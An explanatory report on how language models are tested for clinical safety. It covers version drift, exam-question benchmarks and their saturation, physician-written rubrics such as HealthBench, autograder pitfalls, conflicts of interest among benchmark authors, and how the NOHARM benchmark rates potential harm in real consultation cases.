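# Repeated, Automated and Independent Testing of Language Models for Clinical Safety

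## What is tested, and why tests of health answers must be repeated

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and write answers to whatever people type. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a feature that links the chatbot to a user's medical records. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 230 million in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

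These are a company's counts of its own customers, but outside evidence is consistent with them. In Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026, one conversation in ten was mainly about health, more than for any other subject. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years before. About one in five users gave the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Those people may have no doctor at hand to catch a bad answer. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians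 use AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, though the 81% covers every use of AI, not only clinical questions.

The models behind these products change several times a year, and any change can alter the advice. Researchers outside the companies have therefore begun to build tests that software can rerun on each new release.

### Models, versions and products

A base model is a general language model, such as a GPT, Claude or Gemini release, that people use directly and companies use to build health products. A model version is one fixed release with a dated identifier. Developers also offer aliases such as "latest", which may point to one version in March and another in May. A tester who records only the alias, or only "ChatGPT", has not recorded which version gave the answers. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 free users of ChatGPT had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6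 Sol, so two people could ask the same question in the same app on the same day and get answers from different models.

A clinical AI tool is a product for health use that adds instructions, document search or filters to a base model. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) tested general models alongside four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up medical articles or guidelines and base their answers on what they find. The company behind such a tool can swap the base model, rewrite the instructions or update the document library, and each of these changes may alter the answers a doctor sees. The base model's score, good or bad, therefore does not carry over to the tool.

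### Potential harm

In this field, clinical safety means how often and how severely a system's advice could harm a patient who followed it. The harm is potential because in most of these tests nobody follows the advice. Wu and colleagues warn that their harm rates are indicators for a selected set of cases, not rates of injury in clinics.

Wu and colleagues use an uncomplicated urinary infection, meaning a bladder infection in an otherwise healthy person, as a simplified example. A sound plan includes a urine test, a first-line antibiotic that guidelines support (such as five days of nitrofurantoin) and advice on when to come back. A model that leaves out the antibiotic makes an error of omission, because it fails to recommend something the patient needs. A model that adds opioid painkillers makes an error of commission, because it recommends something likely to harm the patient. One answer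 can contain both errors. An answer that recommended nothing would contain no errors of commission but could still be dangerous, so a test that counts only bad advice will overrate a model that gives brief or overly cautious answers.

Errors also differ in severity. A system that often leaves out a minor blood test may be safer than one that rarely errs but, when it does, fails to mention that fever and back pain can mean the infection has reached the kidneys. A single percentage of correct answers does not show that difference.

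### Rapid, automated, repeatable, independent

A rapid test yields results within days of a release, while hospitals and patients are still deciding whether to rely on the new version. Testing at that pace practically requires automation, meaning that clinicians do not read every answer. Wu and colleagues gave 1,100 tasks to 24 systems in their main analysis, which makes 26,400 answers at one answer per task. A physician who spent five minutes on each would need 2,200 hours, and would have to start over at the next release. In an automated test, clinicians decide beforehand what a good answer contains and spot-check the software that marks the answers.

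A test is repeatable if someone can run the same cases, prompts, settings and grader again, even if the model's wording changes. Most language models choose each next word partly at random, so two runs of the same test usually differ a little. A tester has to know how much they differ before concluding that a change between versions is real. The grader must also be checked for variation, because it is usually a language model too and its developer may replace it.

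In an independent evaluation, people who neither build nor sell the model design the test, run it and publish the results. Developers also test their own products, sometimes with extensive medical help. OpenAI says it worked with hundreds of physicians on its health evaluations, and reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on one of them. That result may well be right, but OpenAI chose the test and had a product to launch. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the published research is funded by vendors, comes from single hospitals, or relies on proxy measures such as user satisfaction.

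### One test run

A run starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Each case is a short text, such as a few lines about a woman with two days of burning urination, no fever and no drug allergies, followed by a question about what to do next. Some benchmarks include perturbations, changes to a case that should not affect the correct answer, such as adding an unrelated item of medical history. Benchmark authors usually keep some cases private as a held-out set, so that developers cannot train models on them. This reduces the risk of contamination, in which test cases or their answers reach a model before the test and a high score may reflect memorized answers.

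Software joins the case to a prompt, a standing instruction that specifies the kind of answer wanted and perhaps its length. It then sends both to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another without anyone typing into a chat window. The message includes the model version and settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. For the clinical tools, Wu and colleagues asked for connections that would not keep a copy of the questions. The software stores the model's free-text answer unedited.

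An autograder, which is a language model or a chain of them, then grades the stored answer against a rubric. The rubric lists what a good answer to that specific case should and should not contain, with points or harm ratings. In Wu and colleagues' system, one model identifies each action the answer proposes and matches it to the rubric, and a second model checks the matches for mistakes. The usual measure of whether such a grader can be trusted is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

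Suppose the stored answer for the urinary infection recommends a urine test, nitrofurantoin and a CT scan, but does not say when the patient should return. The autograder marks the urine test and nitrofurantoin as needed actions that are present, the advice on returning as missing, and the CT scan as an unnecessary action that was recommended. The software then looks up the severity that physicians assigned to each error, calculates a result for the case and combines it with the others, perhaps into the share of cases with at least one severe error.

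The last product of the run is the log. Patil and colleagues list what a report on a clinical language model should record at a minimum, including the model's name and version, the date of access, the prompting method, any sources it searched and the generation settings. Some commercial vendors don't disclose the precise version. In that case, Patil and colleagues ask for the exact dates of use, any changes the vendor announced in the meantime and, where possible, the saved questions and answers. Later readers can still regrade saved transcripts when the model is no longer available.

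### Slow papers and fast releases

Medical research establishes whether a treatment is safe through a trial, peer review and publication, but language models are replaced faster than this process can be completed. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) estimate that a model family has a successor within six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. They collected 11,628 PubMed records on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026 and measured the time between the release of the newest model each study named and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months to about eighteen. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, and half of the trials that named a model gave no version or other detail that would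 identify it.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) reports much the same for a separate collection of 1,845 publications that compared language models, mostly in health. Of the 2026 publications for which a successor model could be dated, 97% came out after that successor. OpenAI's releases that year show the pace. In April, Wu and colleagues gave physicians GPT-5.4 because it was then the strongest model on their cases. OpenAI described the health skills of GPT-5.5 Instant in June and of GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In acknowledgements written no earlier than the end of November, Gabashvili credits ChatGPT 6.0 and 6.2 with help on the data.

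Journals are usually blamed when published tests are out of date. A paper on Google's Gemini and other systems appeared in June 2026, but its last tests dated from February. The physician Vinay Prasad called it "already obsolete" and blamed the time taken by submission, review and typesetting. Gabashvili's dates only partly support this explanation. In the journal articles with a usable submission date, about a third of the total, the model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after the tested model had a successor, 80.6% were already behind when submitted, so even instant peer review would have kept few of them current.

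Automated grading has not eliminated the delay either. Gabashvili found no clear difference in model age, at submission or preprint posting, between studies that used human assessors and studies that used software, although the grading method was identifiable in only 40% of studies. Even a test that takes an afternoon to run gives outdated results if writing it up takes ten months. Publishing each run as it finishes, with the version and date attached, shortens the delay. Wu and colleagues do this on a public leaderboard.

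"Obsolete" is also too strong a word for results from an older model. Gabashvili points out that the release of a successor does not invalidate earlier findings or show that the newer model does better on the task in question. Old versions also stay in use for a while, and there were still free users on GPT-5.5 Instant in July. But results from an old version do not show how the new one performs, so the tests must be repeated.

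Bin Tareaf and colleagues doubt that slowness is the main problem with trials. Among studies of model families still receiving updates, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs. The gap arose because 62% of trials had studied a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. They conclude that trialists pick old models and could pick newer ones. This seems to understate the effect of delay. Their method credits each study with the newest release of the family available on the day of publication, so a trial that ran on an early GPT-4 and took two years to appear looks nearly up to date. A family that was current when a trial began may also have been discontinued by the time it ended. The comparison also includes only 22 trials. Their advice to design trials so that the model can be replaced is sounder, because the findings then have some chance of still applying after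 the model is discontinued.

### Speed and the wrong measure

*Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (2025) accepts that academic medicine is falling further behind the models, but calls for randomised trials like those that medical devices undergo, rather than faster tests. These trials should establish, among other things, whether a model performs equally well for all its intended patients and whether it is clear when the model is unsure. As a first step, the paper proposes an open, worldwide database of how models perform in clinical settings, which is closer to repeated testing than its call for trials suggests.

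The objection behind this is strong. Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A model can correctly answer a multiple-choice question on the best antibiotic for a bladder infection and still never tell a patient when to come back. Asking the same question within hours of each new release would not detect that omission.

Patil and colleagues argue that this has already happened with medical licensing questions. Leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which is known as saturation, and the scores have only a limited and inconsistent relation to patient outcomes. They would treat benchmark results as "a coarse screening step at most". Testing a model on its own can show that its answers are plausible, but whether it helps or harms care depends on what doctors and patients do with those answers.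 Measuring that effect requires a comparison with usual care, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. Patil and colleagues want evidence of both kinds before a hospital or regulator lets a system act with less supervision.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. If this year's version of a model has stopped mentioning the warning signs of a kidney infection, a trial completed on last year's version cannot reveal the change. Rerunning the urinary case can reveal it within days, if the rubric includes those signs.

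## Question banks and physician-written scoring rubrics

The tests that take the least work to rerun use questions with one right answer, so they need no rubric. These are most often multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, such as those in MedQA, the most widely used collection. Examiners have already written the questions and marked the correct options, so a program can send each question to the model and compare the model's chosen letter with the key. No clinician has to read the answers, and two testers with the same answers and the same key will get the same score.

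Models also use little computation to answer the questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question on tests of this kind. A tester can ask a new model thousands of such questions on the day it is released.

### Why exam questions stopped separating models

Most exam questions test recall of established medical knowledge, which the leading models now have. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical benchmarks, measured saturation in November 2026 by running eight models, from flagships to small ones, on each of eight shortlisted benchmarks. It called a benchmark saturated if the three best models each scored at least 85 out of 100. Three tests of medical knowledge were saturated. One contained health questions in several languages, one came from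 specialist board exams and one from British public health guidance.

The difference between two models that score near the top of the scale may have nothing to do with medical ability, because some of the remaining "errors" are faults in the answer key. Warner and colleagues noticed that some of the newer models they used as graders could correct poor reference answers. Contamination may also inflate scores on exam questions that have been public for years.

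A harder exam would delay saturation, but it still could not reveal omissions. The models in *Medmarks* averaged about 24% correct on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 78% on MedQA. Those averages include everything from models small enough to run on a laptop to the best commercial systems of late 2025, so they don't show how much the models of December 2026 can still improve.

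### Thirty open tests at once

*Medmarks* is the largest attempt so far to run such tests in the open. It gathers 30 public benchmarks. Software can directly check the answers to 19 of them, which include multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. The rest require free-text answers, which other language models grade. Warner and colleagues ran 61 models in 71 configurations, since one model can run with more or less "reasoning effort" (how much it writes out for itself before answering) or in a compressed form that needs less memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b did better at high effort than at medium, and compressing a Qwen3 model to four bits per number slightly lowered its scores on most of the tests.

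The 30 benchmarks use different scales, so Warner and colleagues rank the models by a weighted mean win rate. A win rate is how often a model does better than the models it is compared with, and the weighted mean combines these rates across benchmarks. On the checkable tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.66, followed by GPT-5.1 (0.64), Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 0.63) and GPT-5.2 (0.62).

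Win rate is a convenient measure, but it is relative. A model's win rate can rise because someone added weaker models to the comparison, and a rate of 0.66 doesn't measure how many answers were wrong or how serious the errors were. It helps a buyer choose among the listed models, but judging whether this month's release is safe enough requires the underlying scores.

The ranking also changed when the models had to write free text. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led on the checkable tests, came eighth of the twelve models that Warner and colleagues ran on the open-ended tests, while GPT-5.2 moved up to first. Baichuan M3, a Chinese model, is a version of Qwen3 235B with extra medical training. It scored very slightly lower than Qwen3 235B on the checkable tests (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly higher on the open-ended tests (0.568 against 0.516), so the checkable tests alone would not have shown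 any benefit from the medical training.

### Wrong marks for right answers

In early runs, Warner and colleagues saw models pick the correct option and still receive a zero because the answer was not in the form the marking program required. Small models and those with extra medical training failed to follow the formatting instructions most often, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a short answer. The team rewrote the program to accept the letter, the full text of the option, or both. It also standardises capitals, punctuation and spacing, removes stray pieces of the model's reasoning, and is meant to handle negation, so that "not B" isn't counted as choosing B.

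This can mislead anyone who compares versions of a model. If a new release is wordier, a strict marking program will give it a lower score even if its medical knowledge is unchanged. It may lose marks for writing "the answer is nitrofurantoin" instead of "B", though the longer answer is no worse for a patient.

A subtler fault is order bias, in which the position of the options influences the model's choice. Warner and colleagues ran nearly all their multiple-choice tests three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change the medical content, so a model that knew the answers would score about the same each time. Scores varied most among small models, but those of some leading models varied too. On a benchmark called M-ARC, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 percentage points. Some of this could have been chance, since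 M-ARC has few questions, so the team repeated runs with the order fixed. Grok 4's spread fell to 2 points, so the order was responsible for most of the original spread. GPT-5.1's spread fell from 5 points to 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 5 to 2.

A related check used MedBullets, a question set with a four-option version and a five-option version that adds one more wrong answer. Scores fell when the extra option was combined with the shuffling, sharply for some of the smaller models. Part of a multiple-choice score therefore comes from having the right answer listed among a few poor ones, and a worried person typing symptoms into a chat window supplies no such list.

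### Open tests and realistic ones

Stanford's MedHELM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, is closer to clinicians' work than exam collections are and covers a wider range of clinical tasks. *Medmarks* adopted its practice of using more than one language model to grade free text. Warner and colleagues object that most of MedHELM rests on proprietary datasets. Outsiders can read the results, but they cannot repeat the tests on a new model unless the data's owners run it for them.

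It is hard to make a benchmark both open and realistic, because much of the most realistic material is in patient records, which hospitals have good reasons not to publish. Restricted cases are also less likely to leak into training data. *Medmarks* is open but less realistic. By its own account, it consists largely of single questions with single answers and does little to evaluate safety or fairness.

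Restricted access is only one reason outsiders cannot easily rerun many health benchmarks. *InclusionMed* collected 388 candidate benchmarks, 370 of them from 2025 or 2026, and checked what an outsider would need to run each one. Only 104, just over a quarter, came with enough material to reproduce directly. Another 111 supplied part of it, 80 restricted access or attached conditions, and 93 had published nothing usable.

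### Do high scores mean safe advice?

Separate safety tests would matter little if exam results or general measures of ability tracked safety closely, because a hospital could just choose the strongest model. Wu and colleagues checked whether they do in the December 2025 version of their study. They scored 31 models for potential harm on 100 real consultation cases, then compared those scores with the models' results on four general benchmarks and on MedQA.

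The Safety score, which weights errors by severity, had a statistically significant correlation with two general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 37% and 41%. Neither benchmark therefore accounted for most of the variation in safety between models.

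MedQA did worse, with no significant correlation with Safety. It correlated only with Restraint, a measure of how well a model avoids actions of doubtful benefit (0.51, or about a quarter of the variation). No outside benchmark correlated with Completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended everything important. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors in the study, so the scores that companies quote at launch gave no reliable information about the most common type of severe error.

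MedQA's weak correlation with safety is probably due in part to saturation. When nearly all models score within a few points of one another, their scores correlate less with any other measure, even if medical knowledge does matter for safety. The result therefore does not show that knowledge is irrelevant, but a hospital still cannot use such similar scores to judge which model is safer.

With a correlation of about 0.6, a clinic could reasonably use general ability to choose between a leading model and a small one from two years earlier. The correlation is much too weak for the decisions that come up in practice, such as choosing between two leading models or judging whether a new release is at least as safe as the one it replaces.

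### Scoring free answers with a rubric

A test can reveal what a model leaves out only if the model writes the answer itself. Most of the recent tests grade such answers against physician-written rubrics.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, established the format. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested must write the best possible reply to the user's last message in each. According to a comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same type, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might be a fact that the reply has to include, or a requirement that it avoid technical jargon. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. A grader model, at that time GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, according to OpenAI's account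 as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Every score below depends on how far such graders agree with physicians, which is a separate question.

The score for one conversation is

score = points earned ÷ positive points available

where the points earned include any penalties. Take an invented case. A man writes that his left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to have a possible blood clot checked the same day, 7 for asking about chest pain and breathlessness, and 5 for plain language. It takes away 8 for advising him to massage the leg, which could dislodge a clot. The positive points add up to 22.

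Suppose one reply tells him in plain words to see a doctor the same day, but doesn't ask about his breathing and recommends a massage in the meantime. It earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of 22 points, a score of 0.32. Another reply, full of jargon, asks about chest pain and breathlessness but does nothing else. It also earns 7 points and scores 0.32. The first reply gives dangerous advice and the second omits the most important instruction. These faults are visible in the results for individual criteria, but not in the overall score.

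*ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, since good points can make up for bad ones. A reply that met all three positive criteria but also recommended the massage would score 14/22, or 0.64, well above a harmless reply that only sent the man to a doctor (10/22, or 0.45). The benchmark itself counts an answer only if it satisfies a threshold of criteria together. That is stricter and arguably closer to how patients experience advice, but it discards information about answers that nearly passed. A compensatory score is a reasonable measure of overall quality, but anyone who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice has to check the results for individual criteria.

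HealthBench separated the models of its day very well. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0 out of 100, o3 scored 59.8 and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 67.2. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of challenging conversations, they scored 0.0, 31.6 and 46.2 respectively. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, and even GPT-4o scored 88.7 on it.

### The price of a long answer

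A rubric that awards points for things mentioned encourages long replies, because they have more chances to meet a criterion, whether or not anyone would read them to the end. OpenAI now corrects for length, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 9 July. Replies of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 to 350 words, keep their score. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians' questions, and by 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate.

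In the example of the swollen calf, a 3,000-character reply that scored 31.8 before the length correction would score 28.9 under the rule for HealthBench Professional. The rule mostly penalizes padding and does little to discourage warnings that a patient needs, even though they add length. Asking about chest pain and breathlessness earns 7/22 of the case's score, or 32 points, while the correction for an extra 200 characters is less than one point.

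The system card reports scores both ways:

| Model | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | Professional, before | Professional, after | Mean characters, Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 3,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 |
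| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 |

GPT-5.1 ranks first of the six models on HealthBench without the length correction and last, by a clear margin, with it. GPT-5.6 Sol moves from last to second. Both columns are based on the same replies, so the ranking depends on how much brevity is worth, which is more a matter of judgement than of medicine.

The table also shows why old scores are hard to compare with new ones. OpenAI reported 67.2 for GPT-5 in 2025 and 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but nearly all of that ten-point difference comes from the length correction and from differences between runs. In the July card, GPT-5 itself scores only 63.1 before the correction and 57.7 after it. OpenAI warns in the card that figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those at launch.

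### A second saturation?

When OpenAI launched HealthBench, it said that many existing tests "leave no room for state-of-the-art models to improve", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Fourteen months later, the corrected scores had barely moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged that HealthBench was itself approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, the level above which differences in score no longer reflect differences in quality.

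Another possible explanation for the flat scores is that the models had stopped getting better at ordinary health conversations. OpenAI has an interest in attributing the flat scores to the test's limits instead, but the *InclusionMed* results lend that explanation some support. *InclusionMed* excluded any benchmark on which its eight models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less, which ruled out HealthBench. The eight included Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.3, which averaged 55.6 and 24.1 on the project's four tests of work for health professionals. Models that far apart on those tests should not score nearly the same on health conversations unless HealthBench has trouble telling them apart.

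Excluding HealthBench, which deals mostly with conversations with patients, left the project's index with no benchmark primarily for patients and the public. The tests that still distinguish between current models are about clinicians' work.

### HealthBench Professional

To replace its earlier measure of progress, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The benchmark has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or medical research, and physicians again wrote a rubric for each. To make the test hard, OpenAI took about a third of the conversations from physicians who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and included the most difficult conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise appear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI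 says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad, and the scale is useful for little besides comparing systems.

At launch, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Its base model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.1 on its own, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. The eleven-point gap between the product and its base model shows why testers need to score the two separately. However, The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the clinical features and how much from the benchmark's design. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 without the clinical features.

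The *InclusionMed* team published the most recent results in November 2026. It tested each model eight times on each of the 525 conversations, kept OpenAI's length rule and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. The team published a breakdown for the ten models that ranked highest on the project's overall index. Their median score was 69.1 for communication with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions, 48.8 for safety and ethics and 47.0 for medical calculations. All ten models did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis.

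Safety and ethics also produced the widest range of scores of any type of expertise, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The same two models scored 59.5 and 63.7 on general medical understanding, so a hospital that compared them only on knowledge would have thought them nearly equal.

Most of the ten models scored lowest on the criteria for gathering information and asking for clarification. The median model met about 66% of these, weighted by points. The high marks for communication are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rest on only 32 tasks across all five benchmarks in the project. Those tasks are also clinicians' requests in a test for clinicians, so good results don't establish that the models communicate well with patients who consult them directly.

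### When the developer writes the test

OpenAI wrote both HealthBench tests, employed the physicians, chose the length rule and sells some of the top-scoring models. It says it uses the two tests to measure progress, and that it turns its physicians' feedback on sample replies into rubrics and evaluation criteria that guide its researchers' work on the models. A company that improves its models according to its own physicians' idea of a good answer, and then tests them against much the same idea, should expect high scores even if no test case leaks into training. Patients benefit too if that idea is sound, but neither the training nor the test will reveal anything the physicians consistently overlooked.

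In the November results, OpenAI's models may have had an advantage on the company's own benchmark, HealthBench Professional. On its clinical decisions, the two OpenAI models ranked first and second of the ten tested, with 63.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 62.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol, against 59.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 52.8 for Gemini 4 Argon. In PhysicianBench, which a different group wrote, models carry out clinical tasks inside a simulated record system, and a case counts only if every step is right. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61% of these cases and Gemini 4 Argon 59%, compared with 46% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

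This shows that a lead on the developer's test should not be taken as a lead in clinical work generally. It doesn't prove bias, because ordering a test in a record system and writing good advice are different skills, and OpenAI's models may be better at one and worse at the other. *InclusionMed* also has commercial ties, since its collaborators include employees of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, but it publishes its methods in some detail.

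OpenAI has made outside checks fairly easy by releasing HealthBench's conversations, rubrics and code. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, part of a library of tests that the UK government hosts, lets anyone run the original benchmark on a model of their choice with a single command. Such a rerun can expose errors or exaggeration in OpenAI's figures, but it doesn't independently test the benchmark's design because it uses the same rubrics. Reruns can also differ from the original in method. Warner and colleagues graded HealthBench responses with the cheaper GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4.1, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

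### A separate score for safety

In the case of the man with the swollen calf, two quite different failures both received 0.32 because a single score covered everything. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) scores safety and effectiveness separately. Its Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) has 2,069 open questions from 26 hospital departments, designed mainly for Chinese medical practice. Thirty-two specialist physicians checked the questions and wrote the standards for judging the replies.

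The test uses one set of 30 criteria for all its questions, whereas HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation. Seventeen concern safety, such as recognising a critical illness or a fatal combination of drugs. The other thirteen concern effectiveness, such as following guidelines or planning follow-up. Rules without exceptions are marked all or nothing. A model fails if it suggests codeine for a child or an aminoglycoside antibiotic for someone with poor kidney function, however good the rest of the reply is. Where judgement is needed, such as in choosing the dose of a blood pressure drug in chronic kidney disease, a reply can earn partial marks. Each question is also weighted from 1 to 5 by the seriousness of the clinical situation. Safety and effectiveness are scored separately, so empathy and good follow-up can no longer raise the safety score, although each of the two scores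 is still an average.

Wang and colleagues tested six models in May and June 2025. The models averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Their performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk situations, so mistakes were more frequent where they do the most harm. Safety scores were lowest in areas that included drugs a patient must never receive, dose calculations, dangerous drug interactions and severe allergies. All six models are now old, and their scores do not apply to current releases. Reporting high-risk questions separately is still worthwhile, because a single average would have hidden the drop.

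The ranking needs more caution. MedGPT, a medical model from the Beijing company Medlinker, came first with a safety score of 0.912, almost 0.2 above the next best model. The paper's first author and several others work for Medlinker, so the study is not an independent evaluation by this report's definition. OpenAI's tests have the same weakness, but it is more serious here because Medlinker's staff helped write the criteria on which its model beat every competitor.

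Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored so low that its results are suspect. It received 0.06 out of 1 for recognising critical illness, 0.01 for fatal drug interactions and 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions, while the other four general models scored between 0.55 and 0.86. A capable model does not usually fail at nearly everything. Replies that were cut off, in an unexpected format or refusals are a more likely cause than ignorance of common diseases. In the early runs of *Medmarks*, for example, correct answers got zeros. Someone could check this in an afternoon by reading the stored replies. The averages for the six models include these scores, so they are probably too low. The claim that medical models beat general ones rests on a single medical model and a test built by its maker.

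## Measuring harm in real consultation cases: the NOHARM benchmark

CSEDB's safety score is an average, so it does not show how many cases had advice that could have seriously hurt the patient. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), can show this because it rates individual medical actions. For each case, physicians considered dozens of actions a doctor might take and judged how much harm could result from taking or omitting each one. Software then looks up the ratings for the actions a model recommends or omits. The paper's three senior authors lead the ARiSE Healthcare Network, a collaboration begun in 2024 between clinicians and researchers at several academic medical centres.

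### From 4,356 consultations to 100 cases

The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist answers from the medical record without seeing them. Wu and colleagues collected 4,356 of these exchanges from Stanford Health Care, dating from 2023 and 2024, and chose ten of the specialties that physicians consulted most: allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. Three physicians then read consultations at random, looking for 10 to 20 in each specialty that had enough detail and were clinically important. They found 149 candidates.

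The physicians rewrote every candidate case so that nobody could trace it to a patient. They added, removed or changed details irrelevant to the question, such as the exact age, laboratory values or other medicines. Specialists from different institutions then judged whether each case was typical and whether the recommended plan was sound and complete. In 61% of cases they made small changes, such as supplying a missing fact or adding an acceptable alternative treatment. A case qualified only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the text and the recommendations. The final benchmark has ten cases per specialty.

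One of the published cases concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, she had a severe reaction with a rash, shaking chills, unstable blood pressure and bluish skin. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment, and her doctor asks whether she can have her next dose, due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the dose, involve her oncologist, refer her urgently to an allergist and attempt desensitisation only where intensive care was available. The autograder found no errors in this answer. Wu and colleagues' example of a weaker answer came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It described a cautious second attempt as reasonable and proposed a slower infusion with protective drugs beforehand.

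Each case also has ten variants. A language model suggested 20 changes per case, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists picked the ten that changed the presentation but not the right advice. With 100 base cases and 1,000 variants, the benchmark has 1,100 tasks. Every model did worse on the variants than on the base cases.

### Rating 4,249 possible actions

A rubric for such a case has to cover bad advice as well as good. Wu and colleagues asked eight language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, to list appropriate and inappropriate actions for each case. The models produced 17,278 options, a median of 179 per case. A physician, with the help of two models, merged the many duplicates, such as "order HIV blood test" and "order HIV screen". That left 4,249 options, about 42 per case, and physicians checked that each was clinically plausible.

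Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every option without seeing one another's ratings. This took a panel of 29 physicians and yielded 12,747 ratings. Their scale runs from 1 to 9 and combines two existing tools. The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method asks experts whether the expected benefits of an action outweigh its expected harms, and the World Health Organization's patient safety classification supplies the levels of harm. The distance from the midpoint of 5 gives the severity of an error:

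| Rating | Judgement | Error and potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should recommend | Omission, severe |
| 8 | Should recommend | Omission, moderate |
| 7 | Should recommend | Omission, mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | No harm level |
| 3 | Should not recommend | Commission, mild |
| 2 | Should not recommend | Commission, moderate |
| 1 | Should not recommend | Commission, severe |

The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not costs. They could also link options, for example to mark two antibiotics as equivalent, so that a model would not have to recommend both.

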